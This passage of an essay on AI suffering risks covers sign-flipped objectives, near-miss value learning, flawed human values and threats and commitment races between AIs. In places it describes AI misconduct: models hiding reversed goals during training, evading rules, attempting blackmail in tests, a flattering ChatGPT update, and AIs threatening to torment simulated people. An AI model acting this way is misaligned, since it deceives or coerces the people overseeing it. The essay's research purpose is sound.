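The result depends on suffering being rare compared with how much there could be. Someone who wants to maximise something rare has much less to fear from a reversed objective. For example, most futures contain few paperclips, so an AI that switched from making paperclips to destroying them could not destroy many.

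Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and it makes several assumptions:

- The default level is a guess, and the threshold moves with it. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the concern is worth including unless *p* is above one in a thousand.
- The concern works perfectly when no flip occurs. If it removed only half of the default suffering, the threshold would fall to one in two million.
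- The reversed AI reaches the maximum. If people or rival AIs held it to a thousandth of that, the threshold would rise to one in a thousand.
- Leaving the concern out makes a flip harmless. An AI that already held the rest of V would rank the torture of humans very low anyway, so a flip would be terrible with or without an extra term for suffering.
- Nothing except suffering counts. On the earlier scale, with flourishing at 1, extinction at 0 and hell at −1,000, an AI that aims at V is better than extinction as long as *p* is below about one in a thousand. If hell scores only −1, even a *p* of 40 per cent is acceptable.

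The fourth assumption matters most for deciding what to do, because few developers would try to build an AI that valued human happiness but had no objection to human pain. The calculation applies better to values that might be added to V. In Tomasik's example, campaigners persuade people to care about insects, and an AI learns this concern as part of V. A flip would then fill the future with tormented ants and cockroaches as well as tormented humans.

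Tomasik is unsure whether a concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects it is quite positive among people who might research questions like this one, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

### Whether developers would notice

The calculation depends heavily on whether the chance of a flip exceeds Tomasik's threshold of one in a million. Participants in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion prompted by the GPT-2 episode, disagreed about this. One put the chance at under one in a million that an AI starting with no knowledge and trained on the negative of the intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. This participant had made the same mistake many times, and the system had simply failed to learn. Another lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to roughly 1 in 30,000 after hearing the argument,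 which is still more than 30 times the threshold. One participant thought that even a figure of one in a million had a concrete basis, because a sign flip had already happened once at a major AI company.

Neither number comes from data, but there is a strong case that developers would notice a reversed objective. A system that does the opposite of what they want is easier to detect than one that is slightly wrong, and they can switch it off while it is still weak. In the GPT-2 episode, the researchers saw the problem as soon as they looked.

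However, an AI that starts from nothing is a poor model of GPT-2, which had already learned to write before it was trained on the reversed reward. That is why it learned to produce offensive text instead of just failing. Later language models also acquire most of their knowledge before they are trained on rewards. The same participant granted that a sign error could be dangerous if developers "slot in" a goal to an AI that already knows a great deal and takes the goal literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Training on rewards falls between starting from nothing and slotting in a goal. It changes the behaviour of an already capable system, but through many small updates, and people can watch what happens.

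An AI would also find it hard to hide a reversed objective while training continued. The reversed reward favours behaviour that people dislike, so a model that pretended to be well-behaved would score badly. It would keep pretending only if it was already planning for the time after training and could resist the pressure to change. An AI that capable might do so, but the sign of the reward would have to flip late in its training.

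The episode is less reassuring about how soon people would notice such a bug, because the whole training run finished before the researchers woke up. One participant in the *Open & Welcome Thread* expected serious risks to begin during training, when an AI first becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Computing time is expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to keep training through the night. Others replied that a company building such an AI would have staff watching it around the clock.

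Errors can also arise after release. Gwern, another participant in the thread, imagined a system that keeps learning while people use it. A programmer changes what a yes-or-no setting in a database means without updating every program that reads it, and the system starts working against its own target. Tests before release would not have caught the error because it did not exist yet. When someone objected that careful developers would have checks, the reply was that many organisations have careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once.

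The reward errors that do reach the public seem more likely to be subtle. In a lecture on training from human feedback, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it overpowered the main rewards. The usual benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version, which they would hardly have done if it had turned against them. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

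### Where a reversal would lead

Even an unnoticed flip would not always lead to torment. To minimise V, an AI needs an accurate description of V and the ability to act on it. If the description is poor, its reversal is probably just another strange goal, and the AI would treat people as fuel or building material. One participant in the discussion of the GPT-2 bug concluded that everything about the AI except the one error would have to be nearly perfect, which suggested a probability close to zero.

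The GPT-2 bug shows that this claim is too strong. The reward model was a crude copy of human judgement, trained on labels so inconsistent that two labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Reversing it still produced text that people clearly did not want. An AI could therefore do considerable harm with a rough picture of what people dislike, although it would need a much better one to reach the worst possible outcome.

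The effect also depends on which sign changes. A participant in the *Open & Welcome Thread* compared an AI to a website that sorts comments by votes. If the site sorted in reverse order, the most disliked comments would come first. If a bug made each upvote count against a comment, comments with no votes would come first. The participant expected most sign errors in an AI to be of the second kind. For example, many learning systems get a small bonus for trying new things, and one penalised for it would never learn much. Other errors would give the AI an arbitrary goal, and it would behave like a paperclip maximiser.

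Finally, the effect of reversing an AI's objective depends on which outcome the original objective ranks lowest. Suppose the original objective is to maximise the number of happy people. The lowest possible score is zero, and an AI with the reversed objective could reach it by killing everyone. A world full of miserable people would also score zero, but some of them might later become happy, so extinction is a more reliable way to keep the score at zero. Tomasik suggests, half-jokingly, that this may be the only good argument for "positive utilitarianism", the view that happiness matters and suffering does not. Replacing negative utilitarianism with classical utilitarianism would not help, because both rank the same outcome as worst.

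However, an objective that stops at zero would score cruelty to a user no lower than an unhelpful answer. Developers want a chatbot to treat cruelty as worse, so they train it to do so. This makes the chatbot safer while the sign is right, but if the sign is reversed, cruelty rather than silence gets the highest score.

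## An AI whose picture of human values is slightly wrong

An objective can have the right sign and still lead to misery if the AI is slightly wrong about what to increase. Tomasik gives an example, MisconfiguredMinds, in his Reducing Suffering essay on near misses. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but it slightly misinterprets "happy minds" and builds slightly abnormal brains, so the creatures suffer from depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or other severe mental illnesses.

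Whether the AI would fix the problem depends on whether it has made a mistake about the creatures or has the wrong goal. If it wanted what people mean by happiness and misjudged how a new kind of brain would feel, it would probably find out and repair the brains, because the creatures' misery would mean it had failed at its goal. But its goal might instead be something that accompanies happiness in ordinary human brains, such as activity in a certain circuit, or how often a creature says it is content. The AI could then build brains with a great deal of that and very little happiness, and it would not change them if told that the creatures were miserable.

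People already hurt animals in a similar way. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to release them, and Tomasik cites reports that this has become a business, with Buddhist organisations ordering birds in bulk from retailers and hunters waiting to catch the birds again as soon as they are released. Hunters trap birds for this purpose only because some people care about animals.

### Thin suffering in enormous numbers

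The AI in MisconfiguredMinds tries to make its creatures do well, unlike an AI that maximised minus V, which would seek out suffering. Its creatures suffer only where its measure of doing well is wrong. It would still feed them and protect them from injury if it had learned that those things matter. Tomasik therefore expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower than if the AI maximised minus V.

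A low density of suffering can still add up to a huge total. If a depressed life scores −1 and a life of the worst possible torment scores −1,000, tormenting all eight billion people alive today would score −8 × 10<sup>12</sup>. If a single star can support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, as Bostrom estimated, that many depressed minds would score −10<sup>25</sup>, more than a trillion times worse. Someone who doubts that many milder harms can outweigh fewer terrible ones will reject this comparison, but MisconfiguredMinds is an s-risk on most ways of adding up welfare.

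The total suffering also depends on which creatures the AI has learned to care about. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik guesses that an AI might simulate 28 cows with the resources needed for one human. If a cow's experience matters a tenth as much as a human's, those 28 cows matter as much as 2.8 humans. An AI that had learned to care about cows might fill the universe with them and, if it built their minds wrongly, cause nearly three times as much suffering as an AI that made the same mistake with humans. Minds that don't need biological brains might need even fewer resources.

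Software minds add to the total only if they can suffer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that AIs cannot suffer, because language models lack any equivalent of biological drives and feelings. This may be right about language models, but it wouldn't settle the question for MisconfiguredMinds, because an AI that wanted to create happy creatures would try to give them whatever they needed to have feelings.

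A simpler way to avoid the scenario is never to ask for a universe full of happy minds. Tomasik notes that negative utilitarians wouldn't ask for one, whereas classical utilitarians probably would. According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a large fraction of the people involved in AI development hold or lean towards the view that the central goal is to maximise total wellbeing. The commentary attacks that view, and holding it is very different from giving an AI such an order. But the claim suggests that the request in Tomasik's example is less far-fetched than a request for paperclips.

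### Survival without something that makes life worth living

An AI with a slightly wrong picture of human values could also affect people who already exist. Suppose it has learned that people want health, safety, food and company, but not that they want to run their own lives. It cures every disease and ends poverty. It also stops people from climbing mountains, moving away from their friends or ending a marriage, because these things could make them less safe or leave them with less company. It won't let them die either. Some people might settle into this life, while others might spend centuries wanting to escape it.

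Writers on alignment often say that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component can ruin the result. How badly it does so depends on the component. Suppose a good life has ten components worth 10 points each, for a total of 100, and the AI leaves one out:

- If the missing component only adds to a life, losing it leaves 90 points.
- If the other nine are worthless without it, the life scores zero.
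- If it can go far below zero, the total can too. An AI that gives no weight to despair will accept any amount of it in exchange for slightly better health. If despair reaches −200 points, the life scores −110.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts a version of the fragility claim in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, granting that an AI pursuing slightly flawed long-term goals with extreme force would create a world that is "roughly valueless by human lights". Such a world is worth about zero, the same as extinction. The outcome is worse than extinction only if the AI also fills the world with minds, or keeps existing ones alive, and its mistake makes their lives worse than nothing. MisconfiguredMinds meets both conditions. Whether the overprotective AI does depends on how much people would hate living under it.

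### Tomasik's curve

Alignment research makes a good outcome more likely, but it also makes near misses possible. Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of zero or 100 per cent, and the most at some rate in between. If nobody did any alignment research and the result was something like a paperclip maximiser, the risk would be close to zero, because nobody would have pointed the AI towards human values. Perfect alignment research would also bring the risk to zero, and the risk is highest somewhere between these extremes.

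Tomasik gives no equation, but a toy model produces the same shape. In this model, human values have ten parts, and developers have the same independent chance of conveying each part correctly. An AI that learns seven, eight or nine parts is a near miss, and one that learns fewer is a far miss.

| Chance of conveying each part | Far miss | Near miss | All ten parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
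| 50% | 82.8% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 12.1% | 77.2% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 40.0% | 59.9% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 9.6% | 90.4% |

If developers improved from 50 to 80 per cent, a near miss would become more than four times as likely, but their chance of complete success would also rise from one in a thousand to about one in nine. If they then improved to 99 per cent, near misses would become rare again. Whether a little more research increases the risk therefore depends on whether developers are below or above the level where near misses are most likely, and Tomasik doesn't say which he thinks is the case.

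The hump in the model comes largely from treating the ten parts as independent. If learning one part usually meant learning them all, few AIs would end up between a far miss and success. That might happen if caring about what people want were a single disposition rather than several things learned separately.

The curve also shows only the risk from near misses, although far misses and even successes could cause suffering too. It leaves out happiness, which for many people is a major reason to do alignment research. Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are worse overall. He notes that a near-miss AI might have a distorted idea of sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than humans would. But he also thinks that a reversed objective, and more realistic failures close to it, could be so devastating that they make near misses especially dangerous even if such failures are very unlikely.

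Someone who believes the world is on the rising side of the curve might therefore want less alignment research, but Tomasik suggests working on how to avoid near misses instead. DiGiovanni lists research on AI designs that reduce near-miss risk as a targeted approach to preventing s-risks. He thinks targeted approaches might be better than broad ones, which change many things about the future at once and could backfire.

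### Whether near misses are likely

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, an online forum post, argues that preventing s-risks should be a higher priority than alignment. It compares the two tasks to shooting at a range, where it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. The post puts the chance of an s-risk at between 0.1 and 10 per cent, mostly because of conflict between AIs.

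One commenter replied that a hell is very unlikely. On this view, alignment means giving an AI information about human preferences, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A perfect world takes many thousands of bits to describe, and a hell takes about as many, because it is the same description with the sign reversed. So developers with tools precise enough to build a hell could almost certainly build a utopia instead. If their tools were much less precise, they would get an AI with more or less random preferences, and it would kill everyone quickly.

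This is a good argument against the accidental creation of an AI that maximises exactly minus V, but not against MisconfiguredMinds. Suppose a utopia takes 10,000 bits to describe and developers manage to convey 9,900 of them. The chance of getting the other 100 right by luck is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the developers will almost certainly fail to build a utopia. But an AI that has learned 99 per cent of the description doesn't have random preferences. Unless the missing bits don't matter, or matter so much that the rest is useless without them, the most likely result is a near miss.

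A bad outcome also doesn't have to violate every human value. Describing a mind in pain takes much less of V than describing the worst possible world, which may take all of it. The commenter conceded that the argument assumed the least forgiving view of alignment. The commenter also conceded that people who think rough alignment would be enough to prevent extinction should not consider the risk of hell negligible, and thought s-risks fairly likely if researchers solved the technical problem and the technology ended up in the wrong hands.

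The opposite view came up in a discussion of *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, which asks whether the future would be utopian or dystopian by default if humanity survived. One participant pictured alignment as a tiny target, surrounded by a region where developers have succeeded well enough that the AI keeps people alive but denies them something important they value. Human values have many parts, and the participant thought that missing one or two would make life bad. If so, a world where people survive is more likely to be a near miss than a success.

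Another participant doubted that failed AIs would keep people alive. An AI might take control of its own reward signal, or accidentally acquire an alien goal during training. Neither goal would be likely to include people, because "person" is a complicated concept. This participant also thought the chance of full alignment was not very low. If nearly all failures kill everyone and a fair share of attempts succeed, most worlds with survivors will be ones where alignment succeeded.

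The disagreement comes down to two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance of full alignment and *s* the chance that people survive a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that alignment has failed, given that people have survived, is

(1 − *a*)*s* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*]

| Chance of full alignment (*a*) | *s* = 1% | *s* = 5% | *s* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 87% |
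| 1% | 50% | 83% | 99% |

Both participants reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. The sceptic's figures would be near the top left of the table. The other participant's figures would be near the bottom right, because that person thought full alignment was extremely unlikely and that many partial failures would spare people. Greenblatt estimates that AIs would wipe out humanity in about a quarter of takeovers, which implies an *s* of around 75 per cent. At that value, failures outnumber successes among the worlds with survivors even when *a* is 30 per cent.

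However, the table doesn't give the chance of a hell. People might survive a failure because the AI cared about them very slightly and left them alone on Earth, which could be quite pleasant. Concluding that most survivors would be miserable also requires assuming that an AI which gets a few things wrong will usually make life bad, and nobody in the discussion showed that. The calculation doesn't cover MisconfiguredMinds, since the AI could fill the universe with unhappy creatures whether or not any humans survived.

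### What training on human text changes

The argument that an AI's values would land far from human values relies on its goals being close to random, or on human concepts being hard to teach it. Carlsmith doubts both in his essay reviewing the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Language models learn from human writing first, so they have to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before developers train them to behave well. Evolution couldn't have made humans care directly about their genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. But developers can at least try to direct an AI towards a concept it already has.

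Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it, but he thinks it makes caring more likely. This distinction also matters for *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which cites encouraging signs that language models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. An AI could be excellent at moral reasoning without caring about morality, and so could keep making creatures even though it could explain exactly why they were miserable.

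Carlsmith adds that when current models misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task or trying to be helpful. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. This fits the idea that AI values would be slightly wrong better than the idea that they would be far from human ones. It is limited evidence, though, because he also finds it plausible that the motives of current systems would look quite alien if people really understood them.

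If training on human text makes far misses less likely, it could make near misses either more or less likely. On Tomasik's curve, such training moves AI away from the end with the paperclip maximiser, but this could be either towards the peak or past it. In the toy model, developers who raised their chance of conveying each part from 50 to 80 per cent would have much less reason to fear a paperclip maximiser and much more reason to fear MisconfiguredMinds.

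Carlsmith replies that an AI's picture of human values needs to be perfect only if people let the AI run the future without correction. Yudkowsky calls such a system a sovereign AI. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error. He compares these AIs to software that sorts pictures of cats. The software makes some mistakes that no human would make, but people can still rely on it if it correctly sorts enough of the pictures it is given.

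He wants an AI's main safeguards to apply to its actions rather than to long-term outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie, for example, won't tell a lie now even to prevent themselves from telling five later. An AI that treated instructions similarly would stop when told to, even if that meant it could never finish its project. It could do this even with quite an odd idea of happiness. If people asked it to create happy creatures, it might build a thousand. People could then examine them, see that something was wrong and halt the project, whereas the AI in MisconfiguredMinds carries on to the edge of the reachable universe.

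People could not correct the AI's values if they didn't notice the error. An AI that measured happiness by how often its creatures said they were content would produce creatures that said so, whether or not they were happy. Obedience could fail too, because an AI determined to reach a distant goal will look for ways around any rule that gets in its way. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still thinks that if AIs are smarter than humans and have strange motives, relying on them to refuse opportunities to seize power would be extremely dangerous.

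### An AI that copies human values faithfully

In their July 2026 paper, jonleighton and david-veldran argue that an AI could have an accurate picture of human values and still cause enormous suffering, because those values neglect it. They write that aligning powerful AI with society's "current, flawed" values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment", and might make present moral blind spots permanent. Their scenarios include an AI that expands factory farming or spreads wild-animal suffering, one that optimises measures of progress that leave out suffering, and one that reproduces human lives, including their severe chronic pain.

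Suppose people give an animal's suffering one hundredth of the weight they give their own enjoyment. A farm that produces 5 units of enjoyment and 100 units of animal suffering scores 5 − 1 = 4, so an AI that faithfully follows these values builds more such farms. The AI has understood what people value, and it is neither indifferent nor hostile to the animals. This outcome is at the far end of Tomasik's curve, where the risk of a near miss is zero, and it is one of the dangers the curve doesn't cover.

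Factory farming may not be the paper's best example, since a powerful AI could probably make meat more cheaply without animals. Wild-animal suffering is harder to dismiss, because many people value wilderness for its own sake and might want to take it to other planets. A substitute without animals wouldn't solve this problem, since living animals are part of what people want.

Some human values also involve wanting to hurt others. Tomasik points out that for thousands of years many Christians and Muslims have believed that people who don't practise the right religion deserve eternal torture. An AI that copied this belief exactly might make inflicting that torture one of its goals. Tomasik still worries more about a near-miss AI than about human values drifting over time. People have similar brains, and he thinks their shared instincts would prevent the worst changes, such as wanting to create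 as much suffering as physically possible. An AI might not have those instincts.

An AI might also copy the values of only a few people. In another online discussion, one participant expected the powerful to align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else, and called this a near miss that was becoming more likely every day. Others replied that forced labour would serve no economic purpose once machines were better at everything. The participant answered that the powerful want to feel socially dominant, and that robots might not satisfy this desire. This isn't a near miss as the term is used here, because the AI has the goals its makers intended, but it could be worse than a near miss for everyone else.

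The July 2026 paper recommends making the prevention of suffering a priority in AI development, assessing how AI systems affect suffering, keeping AI under responsible human control and cooperating internationally. The workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects present human values as a target for alignment, arguing that evolution and culture shaped them for short-term survival and tribal loyalty, not for the flourishing of large technological societies.

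But aspirations are harder to learn than existing values. Developers can check an AI's picture of what people want now against what those people say and do, whereas few people have worked out what they would want if they were wiser. An AI trained to follow humanity's aspirations would have less evidence to learn from, and its developers would have less to test it against, so it might be more likely to get those aspirations slightly wrong.

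## Threats between powerful agents

An AI that had learned human values perfectly would care what happened to people, and other agents could use that against it. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has no interest in anyone's pain, but it might threaten to hurt people to get iron from an AI that cares about them. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* says that even an amoral AI could have an incentive to threaten to create digital people who suffer, to further its own goals.

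An AI that commits to harming humans as leverage over another powerful agent counts as hostile, even if its only goal is to make paperclips.

### The threat game

Suppose the paperclip maximiser demands resources worth 10 units to the other AI, the target. If the target refuses, the maximiser threatens to torment simulated people, which the target scores at −100. Running the simulations would leave the maximiser 1 unit worse off, and the target thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the maximiser would carry out the threat.

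Paying costs the target 10 for certain. Refusing gives it a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, or an average loss of 20, so the target pays. It would refuse only if it thought the chance was below 10 per cent.

But the maximiser has no reason to carry out its threat. Once the target has refused, the maximiser would lose 1 unit by tormenting people and gain nothing. A target that understood this would put the chance of torment at zero and refuse.

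To make the threat believable, the maximiser has to make itself unable to back down. It might build a machine that starts the simulations automatically if the iron doesn't arrive, and let the target inspect the machine. The target now expects to lose 100 by refusing, so it would comply even if that meant losing 99, and if it complies, the machine never runs.

But the threat may fail. The target may not notice the machine, may think it is fake, or may have committed itself never to give in. The machine then runs and people suffer, even though the maximiser would by then rather save its unit. If the maximiser had not committed itself to carrying out the threat, it would have dropped it when the target refused.

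Committing to the threat could be worth the risk even if most targets refused. Suppose the resources are also worth 10 units to the maximiser, and the target gives them up with probability *q*. The maximiser then gains 10*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above one in eleven. If *q* is 50 per cent, the maximiser gains 4.5 units on average and the target loses 55.

An AI could also commit itself by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might have an instrumental reason to alter its own goals so that it could threaten others, or resist blackmail, more effectively. For example, a maximiser that came to value punishing refusals would not need a machine to force it to carry out its threats. This is another exception to the rule that an AI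 protects its goals from change. The change is effective only if other agents can at least partly observe the new goals.

### Why rational agents might still fight

If the target refuses and the machine runs, the target loses 100 and the maximiser loses 1. Both would have preferred a deal in which the target handed over 10. Clifton asks why intelligent agents would end up in such a conflict in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. The essay adapts the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of wars between rational states, and traces most such conflicts to private information, an inability to make binding promises, or a failure to coordinate.

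Private information is what an agent knows about its own willingness or ability to fight that others don't. Suppose the target can't tell whether the maximiser has built its machine, and still puts the chance at 20 per cent. This time the maximiser demands 30. The target refuses, because 30 is more than the 20 it expects to lose. If the machine is real, the target loses 100, although it would have given up 30 had it known.

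The maximiser would like to prove that the machine exists, but the proof might also show the target how to sabotage it. Clifton suggests that AIs could deal with this by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to know to reach a bargain. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that reveal information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. Such agents always have a stable arrangement available that wastes nothing, though they may not find it.

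Agents can also fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Today A has an even chance of winning, so it expects to gain 40 by attacking. Next year B will be strong enough to win 90 per cent of the time. A would then expect to gain nothing from a war, so B could keep almost everything without fighting. A therefore attacks now. Both would do better if they went on sharing the resources equally, which would give them 50 each instead of 40. But B will have no reason to keep a promise to share once it is stronger.

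AIs may be much better than people at solving both problems. They could let others read their code, or jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why they might fight anyway:

- Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals.
- Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they were able to inspect one another or redesign themselves.
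- Very complex civilisations might be impossible to verify, because the only way to learn how willing one was to fight would be to run an expensive simulation of it.

Partial progress could even make matters worse. An AI that couldn't commit to carrying out threats would often make none, whereas a fairly credible AI might make many and have to carry some out.

An AI might also see little downside to conflict. A somewhat spiteful AI, for instance, would feel that its opponent's losses partly made up for its own. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI would see no downside at all, but expects milder preferences of this kind to make every other cause of conflict worse.

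### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments doesn't help if two agents commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each can check what the other has done only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the shares add up to 120 per cent.

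Neither AI has to be reckless for this to happen. Suppose two flexible AIs split the resource equally, while a committed AI takes 60 per cent from a flexible one, which accepts the remaining 40. If both commit, they fight and destroy everything. Let *p* be the chance that the other AI commits. Committing yields 60(1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible yields 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is below one in five. Two AIs will therefore both commit if each thinks the chance of the other committing is lower than that.

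In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will want to commit as early as they can. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do this at the same time, they crash. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they expect giving in to invite too many more.

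The outcome of such a race depends on which AI has learned about the other, not on which commits first in time. An AI that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. AIs are therefore under pressure to commit before thinking much, since thinking about a rival may reveal what it has committed to.

In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs both decide to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One counts asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

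These rules can give different results even in simple cases. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of its maximum, so A gets about 67 and B gets about 33. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, their minimum demands add up to about 117. Each AI has promised to punish bullies and will regard the other as one.

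Kokotajlo argues that AIs clever enough to see the disaster coming could still cause it, because each would gain individually by committing sooner, even though they would benefit as a group from thinking for longer. He also argues that threats and damaging fights could be more common among AIs than among people, where they are fairly rare. People can't rewrite their own minds to make a threat irrevocable, and some AIs might be so powerful that nobody could retaliate against them. People do still make brutal threats, especially where there is no government to stop them.

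It is unsettled whether commitment races are a serious problem and how easily they could be solved. Within days of publishing the 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating. Kokotajlo says he holds his own claims weakly and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

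AIs could reduce the danger by committing to a fallback as well as to a demand. Clifton imagines a series of conditional commitments: if the two sides clash at one level, they move to another bargaining procedure at the next. This would help A and B in the energy example, provided both had thought of it before making their demands.

### Why an AI that cares about people is a target

Indifferent AIs could have all these conflicts with one another, but they would have no reason to threaten anyone with suffering, because tormenting people would put no pressure on another indifferent AI. A paperclip maximiser that wanted something from a staple maximiser would threaten to destroy staples. If war followed, any suffering it caused would be a by-product or a means to some other end.

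If a powerful AI cares about people, other agents can try to get what they want from it by threatening to make people suffer. Arbital points out that the most effective threat against an AI aligned with human values, V, would be the outcome that V ranks lowest. The danger would come from another AI that had no interest in people, and it could arise even if the aligned AI worked as its makers intended. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI might get into fights with many other value systems, in which case "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead."

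An AI that had not yet taken control could also threaten people directly, because people care about one another. Language models have already tried blackmail in tests. Once an AI had taken everything people had, it would gain nothing more by threatening them. But an aligned AI might control resources that rivals wanted, so it could remain a target for billions of years.

A partly aligned AI would usually be a less attractive target than a fully aligned one. Suppose it gives people a tenth of the weight, so that it scores the torment in the threat game at −10. With a 20 per cent chance that the maximiser carries out the threat, the AI expects to lose only 2 by refusing, so it no longer hands over 10. The maximiser could lower its demand to 1, but it would also lose 1 by carrying out the threat, so a committed threat would be worthwhile only if the target gave in more than half the time. The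 slight concern discussed earlier, which might lead an AI to spare people, would therefore give others little to exploit. But if someone did carry out a threat against such an AI, the simulated people would suffer just as much.

Carrying out a threat could lead to the same kind of outcome as a reversed objective, because the threatener looks for whatever its target dreads most. But unlike an AI that maximised minus V, a threatener wants the harm that takes the fewest resources and still gets its demand met, and it would stop once it had done what it committed to do. The amount of harm would depend on what is at stake. The maximiser might threaten a few thousand minds to extract a few tonnes of iron, but a demand for half a galaxy could call for a threat on an astronomical scale.

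For most people, alignment is still worth pursuing despite this risk, since an aligned AI could also do an enormous amount of good. The danger requires at least one other agent strong enough to make credible threats. If the aligned AI had no rivals, nobody could threaten it, except perhaps aliens. Yudkowsky's proposal to leave fates worse than death out of an early AI's goals would also help, because the AI would then concede no more to prevent any other outcome than it would to prevent extinction.

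### Refusing to pay

Perhaps a well-designed AI would never give in to threats. If the paperclip maximiser knew that the target always refused, it would expect to lose 1 unit and gain nothing, so it would not build the machine. The target doesn't have to refuse every time, because committed threats in the threat game are unprofitable if it gives in less than one time in eleven. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people's strong intuition against giving in may have a similar basis, since giving in encourages others to make threats.

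The policy works only if the target would stick to it even when it can see the machine and would lose 10 by giving in but 100 by refusing. It also protects the target only from agents that learn about the policy before they commit. The maximiser might have built its machine years earlier, based on a reasonable but wrong guess about the kind of AI it would meet.

In the threat game, a target that always gives in loses 10 per threat, while one that always refuses loses 100 whenever the threatener has committed in advance to carrying out the threat. If every threatener who isn't deterred has made that commitment, refusing loses less only if it deters more than 90 per cent of threats. For example, a target that would have given in to 50 threats, losing 500, is better off refusing if it still receives four threats and loses 400, but worse off if it receives six and loses 600. For anyone concerned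 mainly about suffering, the kind of loss also matters, because giving in hands over resources, while a refusal that fails to deter leads to the torment itself.

Some threateners might also gain by carrying out a threat after a refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that members of the mafia can win respect this way and make their future threats more credible. But it expects a threatener's reputation to suffer in most cases. Threateners might also punish targets for adopting a policy of refusal, to discourage others from doing so. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks this makes such policies risky, although he doesn't rule them out.

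The target also has to tell threats apart from trades that benefit both sides, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. A supplier that stops deliveries to a customer who doesn't pay is making an ordinary trade, and an AI that refused all such dealings could never buy anything. If two AIs draw the line in different places, a policy of refusing threats can itself become one of the conflicting commitments.

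Yudkowsky has proposed a softer policy for agents that disagree about what is fair. Suppose the target considers an equal split of 100 units fair, and the other AI demands 60. The target accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other AI averages slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by asking for more. A small disagreement then doesn't always lead to war, but about one in six such meetings still ends without a deal.

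Refusal therefore looks most reliable among mature AIs that can read one another's policies before they commit. It offers much less protection in the early period that worries Clifton and Kokotajlo, when AIs might be able to make commitments but not yet inspect one another's.

### Surrogate goals

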